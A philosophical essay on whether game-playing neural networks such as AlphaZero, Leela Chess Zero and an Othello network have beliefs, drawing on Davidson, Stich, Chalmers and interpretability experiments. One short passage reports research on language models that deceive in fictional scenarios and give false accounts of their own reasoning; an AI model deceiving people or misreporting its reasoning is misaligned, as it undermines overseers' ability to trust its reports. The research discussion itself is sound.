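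A better objection, which doesn't depend on infants, is that a creature can be wrong without understanding that it could be wrong. Malcolm's dog is barking up the wrong tree whether or not it can think about its own mistake. Surprise of Davidson's kind may well require the concept of belief, but he doesn't give a convincing reason to think that every creature with beliefs must be capable of such surprise.

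The third premise is also doubtful on its own. Two animals can respond to the same object and to each other without speaking. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, subordinate primates went for food mainly when a dominant animal couldn't see it, so they seem to track what others see, though perhaps not what others falsely believe. The dissertation *Animal Minds* (1998) goes further and describes a case in which, it argues, a creature without language would show beliefs about beliefs.

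Language certainly extends what a creature can think. *Donald Davidson*, an introduction to his essay on animals, cites Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but can't expect him to beat it tomorrow. Wittgenstein's claim is much weaker than Davidson's, because it allows the dog an expectation. AlphaGo's search tree contains positions that could arise many moves later, which suggests that representing the future doesn't always require words. However, most of these positions are closer to suppositions than to expectations.

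### Applying the argument to game players

Davidson declined to decide whether computers' origins are the only thing that keeps them from being rational. But his second premise would rule out beliefs in AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) suggest that because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, it assumes that both sides have the same general knowledge and play as well as possible. Human players sometimes complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake, whereas AlphaZero looks for the best move regardless. So AlphaZero shows no sign of treating its opponent as having a false belief.

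The network also doesn't seem to have anything like Davidson's surprise. During training, the training procedure compares its prediction with the actual result after the game, outside the network. When the network plays with fixed weights, it never receives any input indicating that an earlier evaluation was wrong.

The case for the second premise, that having beliefs requires a concept of belief, is weak. AlphaZero's lack of that concept is therefore better taken as a limit on what it can have beliefs about. It may have beliefs about chess even if it has none about minds.

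On a more modest reading, Davidson shows only that nobody could confirm that a creature without language has thoughts. This is more plausible for dogs than for networks. An observer of a dog has little evidence besides its behavior, while researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them, and rerun the same position.

### Stich and the problem of saying what an animal believes

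Even if a creature can have beliefs without language, it may be impossible to say what they are. Stich (1979) argued in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* that this makes the title's question moot, and that no further facts about animal psychology would settle it.

Suppose a dog digs where it buried a bone, apparently believing that there is a bone there. The dog doesn't know that bones come from skeletons, and it might be just as happy with a plastic one. Stich argues that people are comfortable attributing a belief with a particular content only to someone whose related beliefs are broadly like their own. The dog's are so different that "bone" is not quite right, and no other word is clearly better. Its state still works like a belief, since together with a desire it explains the digging. But a belief whose content no one can specify hardly seems to be a belief at all. The ordinary concept of belief,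 according to Stich, doesn't determine whether the dog's state is one.

One reply is that a belief's content can be imprecise. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, object that arguments like Davidson's and Stich's make human belief too intellectual and so set the standard for animal belief too high. They propose that belief comes in degrees, and Newen supposes that many species have beliefs, according to Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*. People also attribute beliefs to each other without checking that every related belief matches. A child who thinks whales are fish can still believe there is a whale in the bay.

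Another reply is to describe the belief by the situations that would make it true, instead of looking for the right word. The dog barking at the oak is right if the cat is in that tree and wrong if it is in the maple. This doesn't distinguish "the oak" from "the oldest tree", but it is precise enough to explain why the dog barked and what it got wrong. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* uses similar ideas against what it calls the specificity argument, which holds that we can't give an animal's beliefs precise enough content because the animal has no words.

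In one respect Stich's problem is easier for a Go program than for a dog. A program has no information about what stones are made of or how they feel in the hand. But the rules define what a stone is in the game, and a strong program's play reflects nearly everything about capture, connection and territory that a human player would consider relevant. Its states are therefore a closer match for "there is a black stone here" than the dog's are for "there is a bone here". Words like "winning" are harder to apply, because for people winning also involves pride, money and other players.

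Go is harder in another respect. If a content is just a set of possible positions, exact information about where the stones are rules out every position except one. The stones and the rules determine whether the corner group can survive and which move is best. On the simplest version of this approach, a program that had registered the stones would therefore believe everything that follows from them, including how to play perfectly. No program does. A strong program differs from a beginner looking at the same board in having worked out more of the consequences, so an account of its beliefs needs finer distinctions than those that suffice for the dog. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* likewise finds that theories based on possible worlds face significant problems, and prefers an account by Jon Barwise and John Perry, who describe contents in terms of limited situations instead of whole worlds.

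### Maps and other contents that sentences fit badly

It might also be hard to say what an animal thinks because its thoughts are not built like sentences. The philosopher Jacob Beck has defended this explanation. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* mentions, is how pigeons compare quantities. A pigeon can learn to tell forty pecks from fifty, but not forty-nine from fifty. If it had separate thoughts corresponding to "forty", "forty-nine", "fifty" and "fewer than", it should be able to combine them to think that forty-nine is fewer than fifty. The pigeon seems more likely to have something like a blurred line whose length stands for the quantity. The sentence "The pigeon thinks that forty is fewer than fifty" would then describe roughly what it represents, but make its thought look too exact.

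The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that some thinking could have the structure of a map. Such thoughts could still be true or false, because a map that puts a village on the wrong side of the river is wrong. If someone corrects the position of one village on a map of ten, that also corrects its distance from each of the other nine. Someone who had written the distances down as sentences would have to revise nine of them. But an ordinary map can't easily show that a village is in one of two places, or that no village has a well.

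Networks for board games have at least the outward form of a map. In one late layer of AlphaZero's chess network, the activations form an eight-by-eight grid with 256 numbers for each square. By that layer, the numbers for one square can depend on pieces anywhere on the board, so they may not describe only that square. The grid comes from how engineers arranged the computation. Whether its contents are also map-like depends on what the numbers represent.

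Chalmers accommodates these cases with what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which differ from ordinary propositional attitudes in two ways. Their contents needn't have the structure of sentences, so a mouse with an internal map of its surroundings can count as endorsing a spatial layout. The attitudes also needn't be exactly belief, desire and the rest as people normally understand them. Chalmers also allows for propositions that neither the system nor its interpreters can express in any language they have. Recording those propositions might require new notation, and even that might capture them imperfectly.

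With Chalmers's category of generalized attitudes, we can say that AlphaZero takes the position to be a certain way without first finding an English sentence for it. But the category is very broad. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly has a representation of the current temperature and a goal of reaching another one, and he introduces the category partly to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. So if AlphaZero has a generalized attitude, a poor fit with sentences is no reason to deny that a state has content, but it doesn't follow that AlphaZero has a belief in the ordinary sense.

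### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

According to *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a 2017 post from the European research project REINS, whatever AlphaGo had learned was entirely implicit, and people could get it out only by playing against the program. Human players, by contrast, discuss their knowledge of Go and write it down. Later work on AlphaZero has weakened this contrast. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts have counterparts inside the network. The next step was to look for concepts that human players don't have.

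Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activation at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ its activation at the same step of a worse line, they looked for a vector $v$ such that

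$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

with as few active entries in $v$ as possible. The thought is that if AlphaZero prefers the line because it leads to more of something, such as active pieces, then $v$ should point towards whatever that is. If the point of the line is to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.

To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than a fifth of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct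 from activations on human games at least as well as from activations on AlphaZero's own games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. No one gave them a name or description of a concept at any stage. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

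| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to make the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.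 Schut and colleagues say both puzzles use tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but warn that this description may not capture the concept fully. It would also fit a great many chess games. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The results suggest that examples can convey something that the available words don't, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The sample is tiny, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, as the team acknowledges. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. Student networks that trained on examples of a concept did learn more than a comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more when tested on random positions. The chosen examples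 may therefore have been good lessons in chess generally as well as in one concept.

It's also unclear whether what the grandmasters learned could be true or false. A concept such as "long-term sacrifice" is neither until it is used in a claim, such as "a long-term sacrifice works here." The grandmasters might have become more skilled at choosing moves, much as a cyclist learns to balance, without coming to believe anything new about chess. Their comments suggest that they did learn some facts about particular positions. One of them explained that the quiet queen move stops a knight from advancing and protects a pawn, which is a claim that can be true or false. But nobody could properly state what the puzzles had in common.

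Even that might be expressible with the help of pointing. Someone who has studied the examples can say "AlphaZero takes this position to call for that kind of plan", and another person who has studied them will understand. People do the same with colours and tastes that have no names.

### Knowing everything the best Go program knows

In *Challenge* (2021), Daniel Filan asked people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. By "knows" Filan meant propositional knowledge or, strictly speaking, belief. Someone who succeeded could predict, without testing it, how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as copying its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way without copying the original's parameters.

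A file of weights fully specifies the program, but a person who owns the file may understand nothing about Go. The challenge bans copying, so having the file is not enough. The person would need the program's contents in a form they could think with.

One objection is that much of what the program has learned may have no simpler form. Its evaluation of a position $s$ might amount to something like

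$$\sum_{i=1}^{20{,}000} w_i f_i(s)$$

where each $f_i$ measures some feature of the board and each weight $w_i$ is whatever number worked best in training. There may be no reason for the weights to follow any pattern that a person could learn. But this wouldn't make the program's beliefs inexpressible. Each term is easy to state, for example "this feature adds 0.003 to Black's evaluation", and the trouble is only that there are 20,000 of them. It's also doubtful that each weight is the content of a belief. Many could be part of the machinery that produces the evaluation, in the way that a person can recognise a friend's face without having beliefs about the exact distances between its features.

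Go players use the word "ponnuki" for the diamond of four stones left after capturing a single stone. Someone might know that a Go program values a ponnuki highly unless nearby enemy stones cancel its influence. This knowledge is useful, and it doesn't require knowing the program's exact calculation.

The same example shows why belief shouldn't depend on whether an observer can state it. A program might value the shape before any player had coined a word for it. The word would make the program's state easier to report, but it wouldn't change anything in the program. If the program had no belief about the shape before, it's hard to see how the new word could give it one.

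A less ambitious version of the challenge is to build a system that can answer any question about what the program takes to be true, so that nobody has to hold all the answers in mind at once. Each answer would have to specify how long the program had been searching, since its evaluation can change as it considers more moves. But the system would be useful only if people could check that its answers described the program's states and weren't just made-up, plausible commentary.

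### Language as evidence

Belief probably doesn't require language, but language can be very good evidence of what someone believes. If Malcolm's dog could talk, someone could ask it whether the cat had gone up the oldest tree, and whether it would still think so if there were an older tree next door. Its answers could distinguish beliefs that lead to the same barking.

Language models can answer questions too, but it's often unclear what their answers reveal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss models that researchers place in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. When such a model says something false, it may be trying to mislead someone or playing a character as instructed. A prompt can also appear to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers might be sincere. Asking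 a model to reason aloud doesn't remove the problem. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer.

A Go program leaves less room for this kind of doubt. Its moves are plainly actions, and they affect whether it wins. A move can set a trap, but it doesn't assert anything, so there is no question of whether the program means it.

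This advantage is greatest for programs that learned entirely from self-play, such as AlphaZero, which had no human players to imitate. AlphaGo's first policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, so its preference for a move might reflect only that an expert would play there, much as a language model's sentence might reflect only what a character would say.

Moves also convey much less information than words. A choice among 250 legal moves carries at most about eight bits, and many combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same choice. Researchers can't ask the program which combination it has, so they can only look at its activations.

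## Internal representations in game-playing networks

Researchers need a test of when an internal state represents something before they can call anything in a network's activations a representation. According to Chalmers, most theories of what mental states are about rely on information, use or both. A state meets the information condition for "there is a black tile on e4" if it tends to occur when there is a black tile there. It meets the use condition if the rest of the system responds to it in ways that suit a black tile being there. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Use works better for those but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents, so many theories combine the two.

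### Testing for information and use

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns both conditions into tests that researchers can run on a network, and adds a third condition, that it must be possible for the state to be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets similar conditions for belief in particular. It also includes a use condition, but requires accuracy instead of information, on the grounds that beliefs should carry information about the world by being true.

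Let $h$ be the activations at some point in a network and $Z$ a property of the input, such as what is on e4. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly in a large network, but a probe's average loss on new inputs can't be lower than it. Suppose e4 is equally likely to be empty, black or white, so that $H(Z)$ is about 1.58 bits. If a probe has an average loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 1.48 bits about e4. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a state meets the information condition.

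A probe's success isn't evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects. If an engineer copied the input into a part of the network that sends nothing to the other parts, a probe on that part would recover the input perfectly, but removing the part would never change a move.

In board games, the information condition is easy to meet. A chess position determines which side is ahead and which move is best, so the network's input already contains that information, and later layers can only make it easier to extract. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network. If a simple probe succeeds on a middle layer but the comparison probes fail, the trained network must have done much of the processing needed to extract the information.

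To test whether a network uses the information its activations carry about a property, Harding proposes altering the activations so that they carry less of that information, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task. This is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so the intervention should block every plausible way of extracting it. The same activations also carry information about many other things, which the intervention may accidentally damage.

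Editing a network can accidentally damage it, so a specific change in output is better evidence than a drop in performance. Almost any damage would make a chess network play worse. But if an edit meant to turn a black Othello tile white makes a network choose exactly the moves that would be legal with a white tile there, accidental damage is an unlikely explanation.

### The board inside the Othello network

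The edits in the Othello experiment that Chalmers discusses had this kind of specific effect. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was represented by an arbitrary symbol. The network was given no information that C4 is next to B4, or that a player who traps a line of enemy tiles turns them over. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

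Memorization can't explain this. The team also trained a version only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This version's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best were nonlinear probes, small networks that can do some computation of their own, and they were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20 per cent.

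The team edited the network's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's eight most probable moves and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the altered board, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This second result is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, since it can't have learned the legal moves for these boards from any training game.

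In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network mainly tracks which tiles belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, while one for black, white and empty reached only 75 per cent. Editing also became much simpler, since adding the vector for "mine" to the activations was enough to change the owner of a tile, with an average of 0.10 errors.

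This affects what the states are about. Chalmers gives "there is a black tile on e4" as an example of their content, but "the player to move has a tile on e4" is closer. When the turn passes, a tile stays the same colour but switches between "mine" and "yours". A fairly accurate probe can still lead us to assign slightly the wrong content to a state.

The network seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, and only one of them needs a representation of the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, which wouldn't happen if the network always worked out the board first. This became more common towards the end of the game, when most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has enemy tiles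 beside it. Yet editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examined the question using similar sets of expert and random games. It describes a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves the world's structure. By that description, the edits show that the network has a good model of individual positions, but they don't show that it uses the model in every prediction.

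Someone could accept all these results and still deny that the states represent anything. Stich once proposed that psychology should classify inner states by their form and causal relations, without mentioning what they are about. *Representation in classical computational theories* takes this proposal seriously and argues that talk of content must add more than new generalisations, because any way of classifying states produces some. In the Othello network, talk of content does add more. Nanda and colleagues chose an edit by its content, "make this tile mine", and used the rules of Othello to work out which moves to expect. A purely causal description could include the same activations and outputs, but it wouldn't explain why the outputs match the legal moves on one particular imaginary board.

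### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero doesn't need to reconstruct the board, because the board is its input. McGrath and colleagues tested whether it also represents more abstract concepts that human players use, such as the safety of a king. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn is in a position to stop), to complex ones, such as an overall evaluation of the position. They trained linear probes for each concept at every stage of the network and at many points during the network's training.

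Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's inner layers than from its input, so the network had apparently partly computed them. Many also appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing quickly too. A second training run produced much the same pattern. AlphaZero learned only from self-play, so none of this can be imitation of human play.

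The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. These correlations don't show that the network uses the concepts to compute its evaluation. Even if king safety predicts the evaluation, the network might be using a dozen narrower facts, such as whether there are pawns in front of the king, that together approximate what players mean by the term.

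McGrath and colleagues say that their probes can measure only correlation. They didn't edit the activations for "king safety" to see whether the moves changed, so their results support the information condition but don't show whether the use condition is met. The match in information was also incomplete, since the probes usually couldn't reconstruct a concept exactly.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

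Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that works much like AlphaZero. Its policy network chooses good moves even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network itself considers future moves or just recognises patterns that tend to go with good moves. They used only the policy network, which processes each position in a single pass.

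The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn separately, by moving a rook to h4. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4 affect the choice of the first move.

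The researchers made a small change to each puzzle position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions, then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the run on the original. In one of the middle layers, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Two other squares had an obvious role: the landing square of the first move and the square the researchers had changed. Of the rest, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

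They also traced how information moves between squares. Leela is a transformer, a kind of network with components called attention heads, which in Leela pass information from one square to another. One head often passed information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting only the connection between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together. A probe identified the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy.

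Leela may instead have learned many specific patterns, such as "a sacrifice on g6 works if a rook can reach h4". A network using that pattern would also need information from h4 to choose g6. The probe doesn't rule this out either, because the third move follows from the current position and a pattern-matcher might encode it too. Copying activations replaces everything stored on a square, so it doesn't show that the information about the future move was what mattered.

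In a more selective experiment, the team targeted heads in Leela whose connections follow the legal moves of particular pieces. In the rook puzzle, one could block what the rook heads pass on from h4, except back to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still take in the rook's move but not its effects from h4. Such interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This would be expected if Leela were working out the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the algorithm, nor do they claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

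In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probes were much less accurate at that distance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, whereas earlier researchers had followed only one line in each puzzle. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests it had considered both.

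Some of Cruz's results suggest that the network uses general look-ahead, while others suggest a collection of tricks, and both explanations may be partly right. The network seems to use similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which would be surprising if each move depended on its own set of patterns. But the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and much less in other kinds of puzzle.

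The opponent's replies show why the two conditions need separate tests, since there is evidence that Leela has information about these moves but, so far, no clear evidence of how it uses it. Cruz's probes could find information about the second and fourth moves, but when these landed on different squares from the other moves, replacing the activations there had no significant direct effect. Leela may use the information in a way that this intervention misses. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter.

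### Correct moves that Leela doesn't play

Leela's policy network can also find a winning move and then choose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) applied the network's final move-choosing step to the activations after each layer, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but no longer did after the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

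The middle layers might have found these moves by luck, without representing why they work. They tend to choose aggressive moves, and most of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles were checks or captures. They also play far worse than the full network. In a tournament between layers, stopping after layer 10 gave a rating of about 1,080, while the full network reached about 2,270.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In forgotten puzzles that showed look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's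 displaced the correct move 29.9 per cent of the time. So look-ahead contributed to many of the solutions. In the other 70 per cent, the correct move still ranked first, so other heads or simple patterns may account for those solutions.

The network usually replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move. The team suspected that it had learned to prefer safe moves, which would be sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They shifted the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the choice of move. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best shift let the network solve 519 more puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

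This is good evidence that a tendency towards caution affects Leela's choice of move. It is weaker evidence that a state inside Leela represents danger, because the team found the direction of the shift by working backwards from its effect on the moves, without first looking for a state that tracks threats.

Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the results of a search. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the network's errors didn't simply come from being trained on wrong answers. Leela's value network, which shares most of its layers with the policy network, also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases. Given enough search, the full engine finds the correct moves again.

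The use condition should therefore require only that a state affects the output in the right way, not that it determines what the system does. In a forgotten puzzle, disrupting the state that carries the winning line makes the correct move even less probable, so the state does affect the output, but not enough for the network to play that move. If use meant determining the output, the same kind of state would count as a representation in solved puzzles but not in forgotten ones, which seems wrong. Under the weaker requirement, however, an observer who has found the representation still can't be sure what the network will play.

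### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. Unlike AlphaZero, this agent has no separate search program and no built-in model of how its actions change the maze. But it updates its internal state three times before each action, which gives it some time to work out what to do.

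For each square, the team looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did either. Both facts concern the future, so the team could label the squares only after watching the agent finish the level. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activations for one square at a time, but the probes still did far better than ones trained on the agent's view of the maze. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent seems to store each fact in the activations for the square it concerns.

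Together, these facts described routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the routes develop as the network updated its state. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the agent began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The team could also make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen by editing the stored directions.

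These edits are strong evidence that the agent uses its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences is weaker, because this part of the study relies mainly on examples. A simpler process that extended routes through free squares and dropped the ones that got stuck might look much the same. Even so, the agent began to benefit from extra computing time at the same stage of training as the plans appeared, which suggests that the plans were useful. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Taufeeque and others (2026) also found planning in a Sokoban network that affects its behavior.

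Not every network that seems to plan passes this kind of test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model represented a later word in advance, and whether suppressing that representation changed the words leading up to it. When Gemma-2-2B wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal states for the rhyme, "habit", made a difference only when it was time to write that word, which indicates that it had not planned the rhyme.

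The Sokoban results don't show whether the agent's representation that "the box will go left from here" is a prediction or an intention. The probes can't distinguish the two because they were trained on what the agent went on to do, which would match either an accurate prediction or a successful intention. The edits don't settle the question either, because editing an intention should change what the agent does, and so should editing a prediction that the agent relies on when choosing its next step.

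### From separate features to a proposition

A network might have a feature for "black" and another for "e4" without representing that there is a black tile on e4. If there were a black tile on e4 and a white one on d3, the features "black", "white", "e4" and "d3" would be active, but the same four would be active if the colours were swapped. To represent one position and not the other, the network must somehow connect each colour with the right square, a challenge known as the binding problem. Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositions for much the same reason.

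Part of the reply comes from research on language models. Chalmers describes experiments by Jiahai Feng, Jacob Steinhardt and others in which a model reads about several people and where they live. One probe finds names, such as Greg, and another finds countries, such as Italy. A third finds which name goes with which country, because the activations for a connected pair have matching values in one part of the activation space. Combining the three probes' results gives a complete proposition, that Greg lives in Italy.

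Board-game networks seem to have a simpler solution. In the Othello network, the probe that Nanda and colleagues trained has a separate direction for each state of each square, 192 in all. One of these directions represents "mine on e4", so the network doesn't need to link a general feature for "mine" to e4. Leela and the Sokoban agent keep separate activations for each square, so a feature's location determines which square it is about. Similarly, the position of a well symbol on a map shows where the well is, without a separate symbol for the location.

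This solution works because the board has a fixed number of squares and each can be in only a few states. It wouldn't work for people and countries, because a network can't have a separate direction for every person in every place. It also doesn't obviously cover relations between pieces, such as one piece protecting another. Leela's look-ahead may need something more like the matching used by language models. The probe that identified the third move scored pairs of squares to find which square went with the landing square of the first move.

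The Othello network combines the states of individual squares, even if "mine on e4" is a single label that has nothing in common with "mine on d3". The legality of a move depends on whole lines of squares, and the network gave the right moves even for edited boards that no legal game could reach. It could therefore combine the states of squares in ways it had never met in training.

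## What a network's states are about and when they are false

A belief can be false, so anyone who credits a Go program with beliefs has to say when one of them is false. A bad evaluation may be a false belief, but it may also result from a breakdown, such as a fault that corrupted the program's weights. Or the state may be true, but about something other than what the observer supposed. For example, a car's fuel gauge can be right about the fuel even if someone mistakes it for a thermometer.

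### Zebras and painted mules

One tradition explains a state's content by the information it carries, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) points out that this rules out false information, because a state that sometimes occurs when there is no fire never carries the information that there is one.

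If a mental state is about whatever it most reliably correlates with, it is hard to explain how it could be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Jerry Fodor's example, zebras usually trigger the concept of a zebra, but a cleverly painted mule might too. Most people would say that someone who sees the mule mistakes it for a zebra. But the concept correlates even more reliably with "zebra or painted mule", and if that is its content, there is no mistake. Anyone could explain away any error this way, by adding its cause to the content. Requiring only that the state make the presence of a zebra more probable doesn't help, because it also makes the presence of a zebra or painted mule more probable.

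Dretske's own solution relies on learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and reward connects this state to pecking because of that correlation. From then on the state represents red pellets, so if a red bead triggers it later, the bird is wrong. But a bead would also have triggered the state during learning if the bird had seen one, and it's not obvious why the luck of meeting no beads should determine what the state means.

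Fodor argued instead that the zebra concept means "zebra", even though painted mules also trigger it, because the mules trigger it only if zebras do. If zebras stopped triggering the concept, painted mules would stop too, but someone who learned to spot the paint would still recognise zebras.

Structural theories treat inner states like a map, whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the things they represent. A map is wrong where its arrangement doesn't match the ground. But one arrangement can match several places, so structure alone may not determine which place the map represents.

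Function-based theories, which philosophers such as Ruth Millikan developed, start from biology. A stopped heart is still supposed to pump, because natural selection favored hearts that pumped. Likewise, a state can be supposed to track something even when it fails to.

### Training in the place of natural selection

Butlin draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from feedback creates functions just as natural selection does. During training, a network's outputs lead to feedback, and the feedback determines which combinations of weights persist. The function of a feature that persists is to do whatever made it persist.

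Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people isn't its function. Shea therefore limits the account to a few processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Mutations in evolution are random, whereas training changes weights in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, and that seems right. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept them in existence, however the first one arose.

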